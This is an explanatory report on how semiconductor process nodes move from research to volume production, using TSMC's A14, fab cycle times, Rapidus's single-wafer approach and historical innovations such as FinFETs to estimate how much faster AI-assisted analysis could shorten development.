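# How a new chip process node is developed, from early research to volume production, and which stages AI could shorten

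## What a process node is and the stages of its development

A process node is one generation of chip manufacturing technology. It consists of a transistor design, a set of wiring layers, the rules that designers follow when they draw circuits, and the long sequence of steps that turns those drawings into chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, brought its N2 node into volume production at the end of 2025. Its next full node, A14, is still in development and will have taken roughly six years when it reaches volume production.

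### Building a chip in layers

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is 300 millimetres across in modern factories. IBM describes wafers as slices of long silicon cylinders. The factory, or fab, builds many identical chips side by side on each wafer, one layer at a time. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a thin film over the whole wafer and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography scanner then projects a pattern onto the resist from a mask, a plate that carries the drawing for that layer. An etching tool removes the film wherever the patterned resist has left it bare, and cleaning and polishing prepare the surface for the next layer. A leading-edge chip has several dozen of these patterned layers, called mask layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the metal wiring on top. Making them all takes a thousand steps or more.

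Wafers move from machine to machine in lots, which are batches of usually 25 carried in one box. Engineers also usually experiment on a lot at a time, because they can treat some of its wafers differently at one step and compare the results. They have to wait for those results because they can't measure a transistor until it has contacts, or a complete circuit until nearly all its layers are built. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, so a wafer with 400 working chips out of 500 has a yield of 80%. Early wafers of a new node have low yields, and a large part of development is finding out why.

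Tinker, who spent fifteen years in process development at IBM and Texas Instruments, writes in *Process Development and Process Integration of Semiconductor Devices* that most development happens in fabs that run day and night, with engineers working around the manufacturing schedule. A development lot can therefore spend much of its time waiting in a queue.

### What changes from one node to the next, and what the name no longer measures

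The largest change a node can bring is a new kind of transistor. With N2, TSMC replaced the older fin-shaped transistor with nanosheets, stacks of thin silicon sheets with the gate wrapped around each one. A14 uses a second generation of nanosheets and improves on what surrounds them. According to TSMC figures reported in Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, A14 is 14% faster than N2P, an improved N2, at the same power, or uses 23% less power at the same speed, and fits 28% more memory bits in a given area.

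Some named nodes are much smaller steps. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei described A13, the follow-up to A14, as an optical shrink to 97%. The fab prints nearly the same layout at 97% of its original width and height, which reduces the chip's area by about 6%. TSMC (2026) schedules A13 for 2029, a year after A14, and customers can move their A14 designs to it. Because a derivative node reuses most of its parent's development, the one-year gap doesn't show how long a full node takes to develop.

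Node names used to be measurements. The industry table for 2001 that Kahng (2002) reproduced lists 130 nanometres as the half pitch of memory chips, which is half the distance from one parallel line to the next. Even then, the name did not refer to the smallest feature on a chip, since processors that year had a physical gate length of 65 nanometres. Node names no longer correspond to measurements. According to NY CREATES's *IBM Research Debuts 2nm Test Chip With 50 Billion Transistors*, IBM's "2 nm" transistors repeat about every 44 nanometres and have gates about 12 nanometres long.

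"A14" stands for 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometres, and eeNews Europe's *TSMC announces A14 chip manufacturing process* notes that this label, too, has no relation to a minimum dimension. If every length had shrunk from 2 to 1.4 nanometres, density would have about doubled. TSMC's own figures for the gain are much smaller, ranging from close to 20% for a whole chip, which Wei gave in July, to 25% on a slide that Hardwareluxx reported in November.

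### The stages in order

Tinker divides the work into research, early development, productization and manufacturing. A finer division helps when the question is where the time goes.

In research, scientists look for a device or material that could replace the present one, but they don't yet need a recipe that a factory could repeat. This can take many years. IBM had explored nanosheets for more than ten years when it showed them in a test device for the 5-nanometre generation, according to I-Connect007's *IBM Research Alliance Builds New Transistor for 5nm Technology*. Its 7-nanometre test chip of July 2015 took an alliance of companies five years, eWeek's *IBM Reaches 7nm Milestone for Chips* reported. Chipmakers once planned this work together. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011) set out research needs over a 15-year period and coloured in red the targets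 that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing.

In pathfinding, the next stage, engineers compare the candidates from research, choose a transistor, materials and dimensions, and set the node's targets. In module development, separate teams then find a working recipe for each part of the chip, such as the gate or one metal layer. During integration, engineers combine all the modules on one wafer, where recipes that worked alone often interfere with one another. Managers judge progress in integration by the yield of test chips and by defect density, the average number of defects per square centimetre that make a chip fail.

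Qualification is the formal proof that chips made with the process will last. The *Foundry Process Qualification Guidelines* (2014) from JEDEC, the industry's standards body, describe two levels of qualification. The first stresses special test structures to find out how the technology wears out. The guidelines cover methods but give no pass or fail values. Meanwhile, customers design their first products, and the foundry begins risk production, in which it makes early product wafers before the process is fully proven and the customer shares the risk.

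The last stage is the ramp to full output. Hutcheson (2013), in *From the Front Lines*, put the ramp at four quarters for the 250-nanometre node and found TSMC heading back towards that figure at 28 nanometres. He was more worried that the research and development period before the ramp had become longer. His measure of that period was crude, since he counted from the start of one node's ramp to the start of the next, and development of the next node begins well before the earlier ramp.

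The date of "volume production" marks the start of this ramp. ITRS (2000), an update of the same industry roadmap, dated a technology's year of production from when one site shipped 10,000 chips a month from production tools, provided a second company followed within three months. Output at that point can be far below full output. N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, but it brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

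In the table below, "estimate" marks a rough figure for a stage's length that fits the total time TSMC gives for a node. Chipmakers rarely publish how long each stage takes. The rows add up to more than the total because the stages overlap.

| Stage | Purpose | Typical duration | Basis | Result that lets the node move on | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Find a device or material that could work at all | 5 to more than 10 years | Sourced, two IBM cases: eWeek, I-Connect007 | A laboratory device or test chip that beats the present type | Continues for later nodes throughout |
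| Pathfinding | Choose transistor, materials and dimensions | 1–2 years | Estimate | Fixed targets for speed, power and density | Module work starts before every choice is final |
| Module development | Find a recipe for each group of steps | 1–2 years | Estimate | Each module meets its target on test wafers | Repairs continue during integration |
| Integration | Make all modules work on one wafer | 2–3 years | Estimate | Test chips reach the required yield and defect density | Last year or so runs alongside qualification and customer design |
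| Reliability qualification | Show that the process meets its lifetime requirements | 6–12 months | Estimate | Test structures and chips pass the agreed stress tests | Runs beside late integration |
| Customer design and product qualification | Turn the process into a product | 2–3 years, with 1–12 months for the customer's final approval | Estimate | Customer approves sample chips for shipment | Starts during integration, on early design kits |
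| Risk production | Make early product wafers | About 1 year | Sourced, A14 plan: TSMC | Yield and output steady enough for volume | Fab still installing tools |
| Ramp | Raise output to the full rate | About 4 quarters | Sourced, older nodes: Hutcheson | Full output at commercial yield | Next node already years into development |

Companies turn the "result" column into formal gates. IBM's older system, which Tinker outlines, had six checkpoints: T0, T1, T2, S0, S1 and S2. T0 and T1 covered basic development, with a rising level of product qualification. At T2 an independent assurance group ran extensive functional and reliability tests. S0 and the later checkpoints covered release to manufacturing and the handover to quality control. IBM took the T2 judgement away from the developers to keep it unbiased, so a development team that analysed its own data faster would still have had to wait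 for the assurance group's tests.

### Critical path and slack

Because the stages overlap so much, the total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. A task off that chain has slack, meaning it can run late by some amount without moving the end date. The length of a stage therefore doesn't by itself determine how much it delays the node.

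In a hypothetical project with three tasks, one lot of test wafers spends 12 weeks in the fab. Meanwhile, an engineer spends 5 weeks writing the program that will test the finished chips. When both are ready, the team spends another 3 weeks testing the chips, analysing the data and deciding what to change. The whole project takes 15 weeks, and the test program has 7 weeks of slack.

If an AI system wrote the test program in a day, the total would still be 15 weeks. If it instead cut the final analysis from 3 weeks to 1, the total would fall to 13, because the analysis is on the critical path. Even instant analysis would save at most 3 of the 15 weeks, or 20%. The critical path can also change. If the wafers took only 4 weeks in the fab, the test program would become the bottleneck, and the total would be 8 weeks rather than the 7 needed for fabrication and analysis.

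### A dated example: TSMC's A14

TSMC has published few dates for A14 and has not changed them. TSMC (2025) announced the node in April 2025, with production planned for 2028. On the July 2026 earnings call, Wei said risk production was planned for 2027 and volume production for 2028. He also reported a yield close to 90% on a 256-megabit block of SRAM, the dense memory that chipmakers use to test a process. He repeated both years on the next earnings call, on 15 October, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report of the call.

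The latest news is from a TSMC workshop in November. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) reported that version 0.9 of the process design kit, the models and rules customers use to design their chips, was ready. It also narrowed the dates to the second half of 2027 for risk production and the second half of 2028 for volume production. Hardwareluxx's report on the same workshop gave only the years, so it is safer to treat the half-year dates as press reports of the company's plan.

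The start date for A14's development comes only from press reports. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to Initiate 1.4nm Process Technology R&D*, evidently from spring 2022, repeated a Business Korea report that TSMC would move the team behind its N3 node to 1.4-nanometre development that June, but called it a rumour. It added that pathfinding often runs for several nodes at once, so some work on A14 may well be older. Counting from mid-2022, A14 would take about five years to reach risk production and about six to reach volume production. That fits Wei's statement in July that developing such a technology, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. With nearly three years between N2 and A14, TSMC therefore has to keep about two full nodes in development at any time.

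Other press reports give different dates for trial and volume production. The News International's *TSMC, Apple eye 1.4nm chips as costs surge ahead of 2028* cites a J.P. Morgan note, as shared by an account on X, that expects volume production in the first half of 2028. The Russian report *TSMC ускоряет гонку за 1,4 нм* (2026) puts completion of the new A14 fab's first building by April 2027, trial production early in the third quarter of that year and volume production in mid-2028. 24 Канал's *TSMC вже випробовує чипи майбутнього за технологією 1,4 нанометра* describes pilot runs as under way at the same fab in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the building's steel frame still being under construction in July. TSMC's own target years are more reliable, but plans can slip. Samsung, according to the Russian report, has moved its 1.4-nanometre production from 2027 to 2029.

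If the April 2027 date for the building is right, construction has only a few months of slack before trial production starts there. If the recipe had been ready a year early, production would have had to wait for the fab or start in another one. Wei's five to seven years include this construction, which data analysis won't speed up much.

Wei also told investors in July that there are "no shortcuts". TSMC has a commercial interest in that being true, since it would keep newcomers years behind. The stages offer a check on his claim because they show where the time goes. Some of the six years goes to wafers moving through the fab, some to tests whose length is fixed in advance, and some to people working out what the results mean and what to do next. Tinker cites two of these delays in raising yield, the long wait before chips reach final test and the time it takes to physically examine failed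 chips. Software can speed up the analysis directly, but it can reduce the wait for wafers only if better analysis means that fewer lots have to run.

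## How long one experiment takes

A learning cycle is one round of question, experiment, measurement, analysis and decision. In process development the experiment nearly always involves wafers, so even a small question can take weeks to answer. Hutcheson's *Faster learning cycles* splits the cycle into the time to question, the time to answer and the time to decision. Each decision leads to a new question, which starts the next cycle.

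The time to answer is usually much longer than the other two. It includes the time for a mask shop to make new masks, if the experiment changes the drawn pattern, for the fab to process the wafers, and for engineers to measure them and analyse the data. A full-flow lot, for example, goes through every step so that engineers can test working circuits. If masks take 10 days, wafer processing 60, measurement 5, analysis 7 and the decision 7, with the next question counted as part of the decision, the cycle lasts 89 days. These durations are assumed, and 60 days is optimistic for an ordinary lot at a leading-edge node.

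### Masks

Engineers can reuse existing masks and skip the 10-day wait if they are only changing a recipe, such as the temperature of a heating step. When a full-flow lot needs a new set, it can start once the first few masks arrive. Most of the others can arrive later without delaying the lot, because the fab won't need the masks for the top wiring until weeks into the run.

Mask making starts with optical proximity correction, in which software distorts the drawing to cancel the blur that light causes in patterns this small. An electron beam then writes the corrected pattern onto the mask, and the mask shop inspects the result and ships it. Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2017 on a survey of mask makers by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group, in which the average time to produce and ship a mask was 7.3 days at the 28-nanometre node and 12.8 days at 20 and 16 nanometres. The average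 fell to 8.7 days at 14 nanometres, and the mask makers expected 9.5 days at 10 and 7. Writing the pattern was the main reason masks took so long. A new machine with 262,144 parallel beams could write a mask in 10 hours, while an older one needed 30.

The computing has since become much faster. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of cuLitho, NVIDIA's software for running mask correction on graphics processors. On 25 layouts for a 3-nanometre process at imec, a Belgian research institute, cuLitho was on average 34 times faster than correction on ordinary processors. The team then trained a neural network to predict a nearly finished mask as the starting point. This halved the number of correction rounds and raised the speed-up to 57 times, not counting the time to train the network. Most of the gain therefore came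 from moving the calculation to graphics processors, and AI added a factor of 1.7.

The team had to move nearly all of the software because the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit the total gain, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Simulating the image often takes about half of the correction time, so even an instant simulation would only double the overall speed.

The same rule applies to the learning cycle. If we again assume a figure, and say that correction takes 2 of the 10 mask days, making it 57 times faster shortens the cycle from 89 days to about 87, or 2%. The electron beam still has to write the mask, and the wafers still take 60 days. The actual saving may be less than 2 days. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimated the benefit for a production site, they kept the output at 30 layers a day and used the speedup to shrink the data centre from 1,403 racks of computers to 118. A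 chipmaker that already owns enough servers would mostly save money and electricity.

Better masks could save more time than faster computing. The team used some of the extra computing power to keep the pattern usable when the scanner is slightly out of focus, which reduced the speed-up from 57 times to 24 times. On real wafers, these masks worked over a 35% wider range of focus. If that prevents a failed pattern, the engineers avoid a second mask and possibly a second lot. But NVIDIA sells the hardware, and the masks in the comparison had no such focus correction, so the 35% doesn't show how cuLitho would compare with the best masks a chipmaker could already make.

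### Why wafers take months

Cycle time is the calendar time that a lot takes to pass through the fab, waiting included. The usual estimate is simple:

cycle time = number of mask layers × days per layer

In a 2017 Semiconductor Engineering article, Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley said the average fab takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best takes 0.8. The article listed 40 to 50 layers at 28 nanometres, 60 at 14 and 10, and an expected 80 to 85 at 7, with cycle times of roughly 40, 60, and 80 to 85 days respectively. These times assume about one day per layer, the fast end of Leachman's range for an average fab. At 1.5 days per layer, 80 layers take 120 days.

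Other estimates are longer still. An explainer by an engineer at EmbeddedRelated cites figures of 1.4 to 2.8 days per layer for five fabs around 2000, and 1.5 to 2 days from a chip designer in 2019. The engineer estimates 1 to 2 days and thinks the upper part of that range is more likely.

The old trend in layers can't be extended to today's nodes, because the article's projection of 100 layers at 5 nanometres assumed that fabs would keep using older scanners, which need several exposures to print one dense layer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners can often print such a layer in one exposure. Michael Lercel of ASML, which makes them, expected EUV to save at least a month at 7 nanometres. Chipmakers have since adopted it widely. A chart by Ishimaru (2024) in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* shows the number of EUV masks rising 6.5-fold between the 7- and 3-nanometre nodes.

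Current cycle times are harder to establish because fabs keep them secret. The US Semiconductor Industry Association, as quoted by EmbeddedRelated, gave an average of 12 weeks in 2021 and 14 to 20 weeks (98 to 140 days) for advanced processes. *Up and Running with Rapidus* (Koike, 2025) used 120 days for a standard lot in a conventional fab. Ishimaru put the time to make an advanced logic wafer at nearly six months. Koike and Ishimaru both work for Rapidus, a Japanese foundry that markets itself on speed, so they have a reason to make the rest of the industry look slow. Still, 120 days is in the middle of the industry association's range, and roughly 100 to 140 days is a fair estimate for an ordinary lot at the leading edge.

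Wafers spend most of that time waiting. Some of the waiting comes from moving wafers in lots. Leachman's example is a scanner that needs about one minute per wafer. A lot can still spend 45 minutes there, because no wafer leaves until the whole lot has gone through. The longer waits come from queues in front of busy machines. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, connects the queues to the cycle time:

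average cycle time = lots in the fab ÷ lots started per month

By Little's law, a fab that holds 12,000 unfinished lots and starts 4,000 a month has an average cycle time of three months. At constant output, a fab can therefore shorten its average cycle time only by holding fewer unfinished lots. The law doesn't apply to a new fab that is still filling up, because it starts more lots than it finishes.

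The number of unfinished lots depends largely on how busy the machines are. For a single machine at which lots arrive at random, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait:

average wait = s × u ÷ (1 − u) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2

Here s is the average processing time, u is utilisation (the share of time the machine is busy), and c is the standard deviation of the processing times divided by their average, which measures how irregular they are. If s is one hour and c is 1, the average wait is one hour at 50% utilisation, 4 hours at 80%, 9 hours at 90% and 19 hours at 95%. At 95%, the machine has only three spare minutes per hour to work off a backlog, so a short breakdown causes a long queue. If every lot took exactly one hour, c would be 0 and the average wait would be half as long.

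Real fabs follow this formula only loosely. INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* compared the theory with about 2,200 weekly observations from a year and a half of factory data. Irregular processing times had the strongest correlation with cycle time, but it was only 0.13, which in a simple linear fit explains less than 2% of the variation. For single types of equipment, the correlation ranged from −0.24 to 0.83. Utilisation had a correlation of −0.10, though under the formula it should be positive. INFICON attributes this to managers sending more staff to some machines when they get busy, which hides the effect. That is plausible, but INFICON sells products for shortening cycle times and has published only a summary. The weak correlations also suggest that a scheduling program trained on such data would miss many causes of delay.

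A fab can always cut its cycle time by starting fewer wafers. In a production fab this leaves very expensive machines idle, so managers accept queues of waiting wafers. A development fab has more freedom to start fewer wafers, unless it also makes products.

### Hot lots

Managers can speed up a few urgent lots, called hot lots, by moving them to the front of the queue at every machine. For the most urgent lots, staff may keep the next machine free before the wafers arrive. Processing takes as long as before. In Koike's figures for a conventional fab, the highest priority cuts the cycle time from 120 days to 50. If those figures are right, at least 70 of the 120 days were spent waiting, and the 60 days in the illustrative cycle are realistic for a high-priority development lot.

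Giving some lots priority makes the others wait longer, because the machines run no faster. Other lots are barely delayed if hot lots make up 2% of the wafers, but if half the wafers are in hot lots, those lots mostly wait for one another. Keeping machines free for hot lots also lowers the fab's output. A company can therefore run its most important experiments at hot-lot speed, but it can't develop a whole node that way unless it gives up a lot of capacity.

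### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Rapidus wants to shorten the cycle time of every lot by using single-wafer machines in place of the batch machines that conventional fabs use for some steps. A batch furnace heats many wafers together, which is efficient but slow for any one lot. Suppose a furnace takes 100 wafers and runs for five hours. A lot of 25 may have to wait for three other lots before it starts its five hours inside. A machine that heats one wafer at a time, for three minutes each, has the same hourly output but finishes the lot in 75 minutes.

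Koike expects that using single-wafer machines throughout would cut the time for a standard lot from 120 days to 50, and for a hot lot from 50 days to 15. These numbers come from Rapidus's own research, and Koike presented them as a concept. In *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, van Gerven (2025) called the 15 days unprecedented but reported them as a promise.

In support of the plan, Ishimaru showed a simulation that Koike had published in 2000. In the simulation, replacing a mix of batch and single-wafer machines with only single-wafer machines cut the cycle time by 40% for lots of 25 wafers and by 60% for lots of 13. Rapidus's target of going from 120 days to 50 is a 58% cut, so the simulation supports it only if the fab also halves its lots. With ordinary lots of 25, a 40% cut would leave 72 days. Smaller lots move faster because each wafer waits for fewer others, but halving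 the lots doubles the number of carriers that the fab has to move. Rapidus plans to handle this with a new transport grid modelled on automated warehouses, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025*.

There is also a precedent in Trecenti, a Japanese fab that Koike ran in the early 2000s using only single-wafer machines. *Single-Wafer Technology in a 300-mm Wafer Fab* describes how Trecenti replaced slow steps. For example, a 20-second step at about 1,000°C replaced a furnace step that took 10 to 20 minutes at the same temperature. The paper reports that the fab demonstrated 0.25 days per layer on a 180-nanometre process. Solid State Technology's *Is total single wafer the fundamental change the industry needs?* gives a similar record, 25 layers in 5.8 days, but puts the normal pace at 1.0 day per layer, about four times slower. That normal pace was faster than the 1.4 to 2.8 days per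 layer in the surveys from around 2000, but no faster than the best conventional fabs that Leachman described in 2017.

Single-wafer processing lowers throughput. If the single-wafer heater in the example needed six minutes per wafer instead of three, the fab would have to buy two to keep up with the furnace. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* notes that some machines will process fewer wafers per hour, that the equipment is more complex and costly, and that moving wafers individually adds work. It also warns that the lower throughput could lengthen production cycles, which would happen if lots queued for the slower machines. Jacobs (2026), in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans while eyeing factories on the Moon*, describes the service as an express lane for customers who pay extra and says it is unclear whether it can work economically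 at large volumes.

Rapidus has published one measured result. By Koike's account, its first lot entered the fab on 16 June 2025 and finished 12 days and 18 hours later, on 28 June. Testing then lasted until 10 July, when Rapidus confirmed that its transistors worked. The whole experiment therefore took 24 days, about half of which was testing. Converge Digest reports only 12 days from the lot's start to the result, which doesn't fit these dates.

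This lot is weak evidence for the 15-day claim. It ran in a new fab with almost no other wafers, so there was little waiting time for priority treatment to remove. The announced result concerned single transistors, which engineers can test long before a wafer has all its wiring, and Koike did not say how many layers the lot had. According to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025), he also didn't disclose how many working chips it produced. Sources also give different figures for the normal time. A 2026 newspaper column in Asia Today, whose writer had interviewed Rapidus, compared the 12 days with a usual one and a half to two months, which would make the lot about four times faster than normal. Koike's figure of 120 days would make it more than nine times faster.

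Rapidus's performance on complete circuits in a busy fab matters more. Tom's Hardware reported that the company had not published a yield as of July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, citing Bloomberg's sources, said in November that Rapidus had missed a summer target for working memory cells. About 15 cycles of 24 days fit into the year after the first result. If the report is right, short cycles were not enough for Rapidus to solve its problems on schedule.

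Single-wafer machines may also let engineers learn more from each lot. In a furnace, all wafers get the same treatment. With single-wafer machines, Rapidus (2025) says, engineers can adjust the process for one wafer, inspect the result and, if the change works, apply it to the following wafers. When engineers can judge the change right after that step, one lot could replace several. The benefit is smaller when they have to test a finished circuit, because all 25 wafers still have to reach the end of the line.

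### What slow analysis costs

After the fab, the wafers go to measurement and analysis. Electrical tests are often quick, but finding out why a transistor failed can require cutting through it and examining the slice under an electron microscope. Hutcheson argues that delays at this stage drove several companies out of leading-edge chipmaking. To save money, they had moved their analysis laboratories to a central site or hired outside ones. The average time to get an answer had been half a day to a day, and it rose to one to two weeks. He estimates that the companies saved less than $100 million and put billions in development spending at risk.

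Hutcheson reasons that, because much of development is serial, a company that waits 14 days for an answer loses up to 13 days per cycle to a rival that waits one day. He concludes that the slower company is a quarter behind after a week, a year behind after a month and a whole node behind after two months. His arithmetic is right, since the faster company gets seven answers in seven days and the slower one needs 98 days for the same seven, which puts it 91 days behind. After 60 answers the gap is 780 days, or a little over two years, which was then about the time between nodes.

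But this assumes that waiting for the laboratory is the entire cycle. One day is too short to make wafers, so the one-day answer must refer to analysing samples the team already has. Making wafers lengthens each cycle, so the 13-day delay occurs less often. In the illustrative full-flow cycle, the delay raises the total from 89 to 102 days. The slow company still falls a quarter of a year behind after seven cycles, but those cycles take the fast company 20 months instead of one week.

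A delay of 13 days per cycle is still serious, at 15% of the full-flow cycle, and it would nearly double a two-week cycle. Hutcheson adds that people who wait a long time for a result forget where they were and need time to catch up, but his calculation leaves out this time. He calls the gains from faster cycles "exponential, not additive", although his calculation only adds 13 days per cycle.

Hutcheson's historical evidence is also thin. He doesn't name the companies or give their cycle times, and he admits that events didn't fit his calculations exactly. These companies fell behind after the 130-nanometre node, and most had given up by 65 nanometres. Rising capital costs could also explain much of this, although Hutcheson thinks they are blamed too much. The safest conclusion is that slow analysis can delay a company by weeks or months over a node, particularly where experiments are short.

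The one-to-two-week delay in Hutcheson's account came from moving or outsourcing the laboratories, so it probably included shipping samples and waiting for a turn at the microscope. AI that interprets images faster would not remove those delays, but a laboratory next to the fab would. Rapidus opened one beside its fab in April 2026 for physical, chemical and electrical analysis, according to MForum.ru.

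### Two illustrative cycles with faster analysis

Engineers can answer some questions without a full-flow lot by running a short loop, an experiment that includes only the few steps under study, such as depositing a film and etching a pattern into it. The table compares the full-flow cycle above with a short loop that reuses existing masks. All durations are illustrative, and the "faster" columns assume that AI makes analysis and decisions ten times faster.

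| Task | Full flow (days) | Full flow, faster (days) | Short loop (days) | Short loop, faster (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wafer processing | 60 | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| Measurement | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Analysis | 7 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Decision | 7 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 89 | 76.4 | 14 | 6.8 |
| Time saved | | 14% | | 51% |

The same tenfold improvement saves 14% of one cycle and 51% of the other because of Amdahl's law. If analysis and decisions make up a share f of the cycle and become k times faster, the time saved is:

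share of time saved = f × (1 − 1 ÷ k)

Analysis and decisions take 14 of the 89 days in the full flow (f = 16%) and 8 of the 14 days in the short loop (f = 57%). If AI sped up only these steps, it could save at most those shares of the time, even by making both instant. In the full flow, making them a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster would save only about one more day.

Faster analysis saves a larger share of the cycle when wafers spend less time in the fab. If the full-flow lot has no priority and spends 120 days in the fab, the cycle lasts 149 days and faster analysis saves 8%. If Rapidus achieves its 15 days for hot lots, the cycle lasts 44 days and the same improvement saves 29%. Cutting wafer processing from 60 days to 15 removes 45 days from the cycle, compared with fewer than 13 from the AI.

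The assumption about decisions is more doubtful than the one about analysis. A program can sort measurements and suggest a next experiment in minutes, but part of the week before a decision often goes to waiting for a meeting or for a manager to approve an expensive lot. If analysis becomes ten times faster and decisions take as long as they do now, the full-flow saving falls to 7% and the short-loop saving to 26%.

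In practice, teams also start new lots before earlier ones finish. If a team starts a full-flow lot every week, it will have started about a dozen more by the time it acts on the first result. With faster analysis it acts almost 13 days earlier, so about two fewer lots repeat a fault found in the first one. That saves wafers, but it shortens the project only if the result was on the critical path.

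Short loops gain the most from AI, but they also need wafers and machine time. NY CREATES's *Infrastructure and Capabilities* gives the yearly capacity of its research line in New York as more than 10,000 full-flow wafers or more than 40,000 short-loop wafers. With lots of 25, this is about 8 full-flow or 31 short-loop lots a week, shared among all the companies that use the line. A team that cuts its short loop from 14 days to 7 will want to start twice as many lots. If the line was already busy, the extra lots raise its utilisation and lengthen its queues, so the team loses some of the time it saved in analysis waiting in the fab. To keep the full gain, the team would need more machines or a way to learn as much from fewer wafers.

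## Research: from a first laboratory device to a production option

Testing a new material often requires only a film on a wafer or a single transistor, so many experiments at this stage take days or weeks. Research still takes longer than any other stage, partly because some problems are not yet understood and partly because chipmakers don't need a replacement while the existing technology works well enough for the next node.

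The research stage ends when a development team accepts the new device as an option for a production node. Bohr's *The Invention of Uniaxial Strained Silicon Transistors at Intel* describes the company's components research group, which explores ideas several years ahead of production. For each node, some of its members join development engineers in a temporary pathfinding group.

### Strained silicon, copper and FinFETs

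Stretching or squeezing a silicon crystal changes how fast charge moves through it. In 1992, a group led by a Stanford researcher showed that controlled strain could as much as double the speed, as Weiss recounted in Science News.

Intel arrived at its own version partly by accident. In the 1990s, its researchers put silicon-germanium into the two ends of each transistor to lower the electrical resistance. The transistors carried more current than the models predicted. After much discussion and experiment, the engineers concluded that the silicon-germanium was squeezing the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. By Bohr's account, Intel had promising transistors in 1999, the first yield results from memory test chips in 2001, and products in 2003.

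IBM took nearly as long to replace aluminium wiring with copper, which conducts better. Copper atoms that stray into silicon can ruin the transistors, so the wires needed a barrier around them. Engineers also couldn't pattern copper the way they patterned aluminium. So IBM etched trenches into the insulator, lined them with the barrier, filled them with copper from a plating bath and polished off the excess. In *Copper On-Chip Interconnections*, Andricacos dates the first wafers plated this way to the turn of 1990.

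The programme nearly ended in 1993 and 1994, partly because the researchers had paired copper with a soft plastic insulator that was hard to manufacture. They went back to silicon dioxide. According to IBM's *Copper interconnects*, the factory gave them a list of nine obstacles, and they had six weeks to prove they could deal with them. *One big wire change from 1997 still helping chips achieve tiny scale* (Edelstein, 2017) reports that the new wiring passed preliminary stress tests on circuits by 1995. Development and qualification took two more years. The first chips shipped in June 1998 according to Andricacos, or in September according to IBM.

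The FinFET took much longer. In a flat transistor, the gate sits on top of the channel, and the current gets harder to stop as the channel gets shorter. A FinFET raises the channel into a fin so the gate can cover three sides. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, traces the concept to a device that Hitachi researchers demonstrated in 1989. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, under a contract from the US defence research agency DARPA, published its version in 1999. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011), co-inventor Chenming Hu recalled predicting around 2000 that production was about ten years away. Intel (2011) announced volume production in May 2011, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates the first commercial chips to 2012.

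### Lead times compared

The table below adds three more innovations. High-k metal gate replaced the transistor's insulator and gate, and *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) gives its dates. The nanosheet replaced the fin. Backside power moves the power supply wires to the underside of the wafer. *A Review of the Gate-All-Around Nanosheet FET Process Opportunities* (Mukesh and Zhang, 2022) cites the papers that provide the earliest dates for nanosheets and backside power. IEEE Spectrum's *Nanosheets* covered IBM's 2017 test chips.

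| Innovation | First device | First integrated circuit | First volume product | Years from device | Years from circuit | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | 1992, Stanford | 2001, Intel memory test chips | 2003, Intel 90 nm | 11 | 2 | Weiss; Bohr |
| Copper wiring | 1989–90, IBM plated wafers | 1995, IBM test circuits | 1998, IBM PowerPC | 8–9 | 3 | Andricacos; Edelstein |
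| High-k metal gate | 2003, Intel | 2006, Intel memory test chip | 2007, Intel 45 nm | 4 | 2 | Bohr and colleagues |
| FinFET | 1989, Hitachi | 2011, Intel processor | 2012, Intel 22 nm | 23 | 1 | IEEE; Intel; Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |
| Nanosheet | 2004, Samsung | 2017, IBM test chips | 2022, Samsung 3 nm | 18 | 5 | Mukesh and Zhang; IEEE Spectrum; Samsung announcement |
| Backside power | 2019, design study only | 2023, Intel test chip | 2025, Intel 18A | 6 | 2 | Mukesh and Zhang; Intel announcements |

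The intervals depend heavily on which event counts as the first. If the FinFET begins with the Berkeley paper instead of the Hitachi device, its lead time falls from 23 years to 13. High-k metal gate looks fast because the table starts with the first transistor that combined the new insulator with the new gate. Intel had already spent about seven years looking for the insulator, and including them would bring the total to about 11. Anyone who promises to halve the time from laboratory to fab therefore has to specify the starting event.

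The intervals from the first circuit are shorter and vary less, from one to five years. This is partly because a company builds a large test circuit only when it already expects the device to work. The FinFET figure is too low because the table counts a complete processor as the first circuit, although researchers had made simpler FinFET circuits years earlier.

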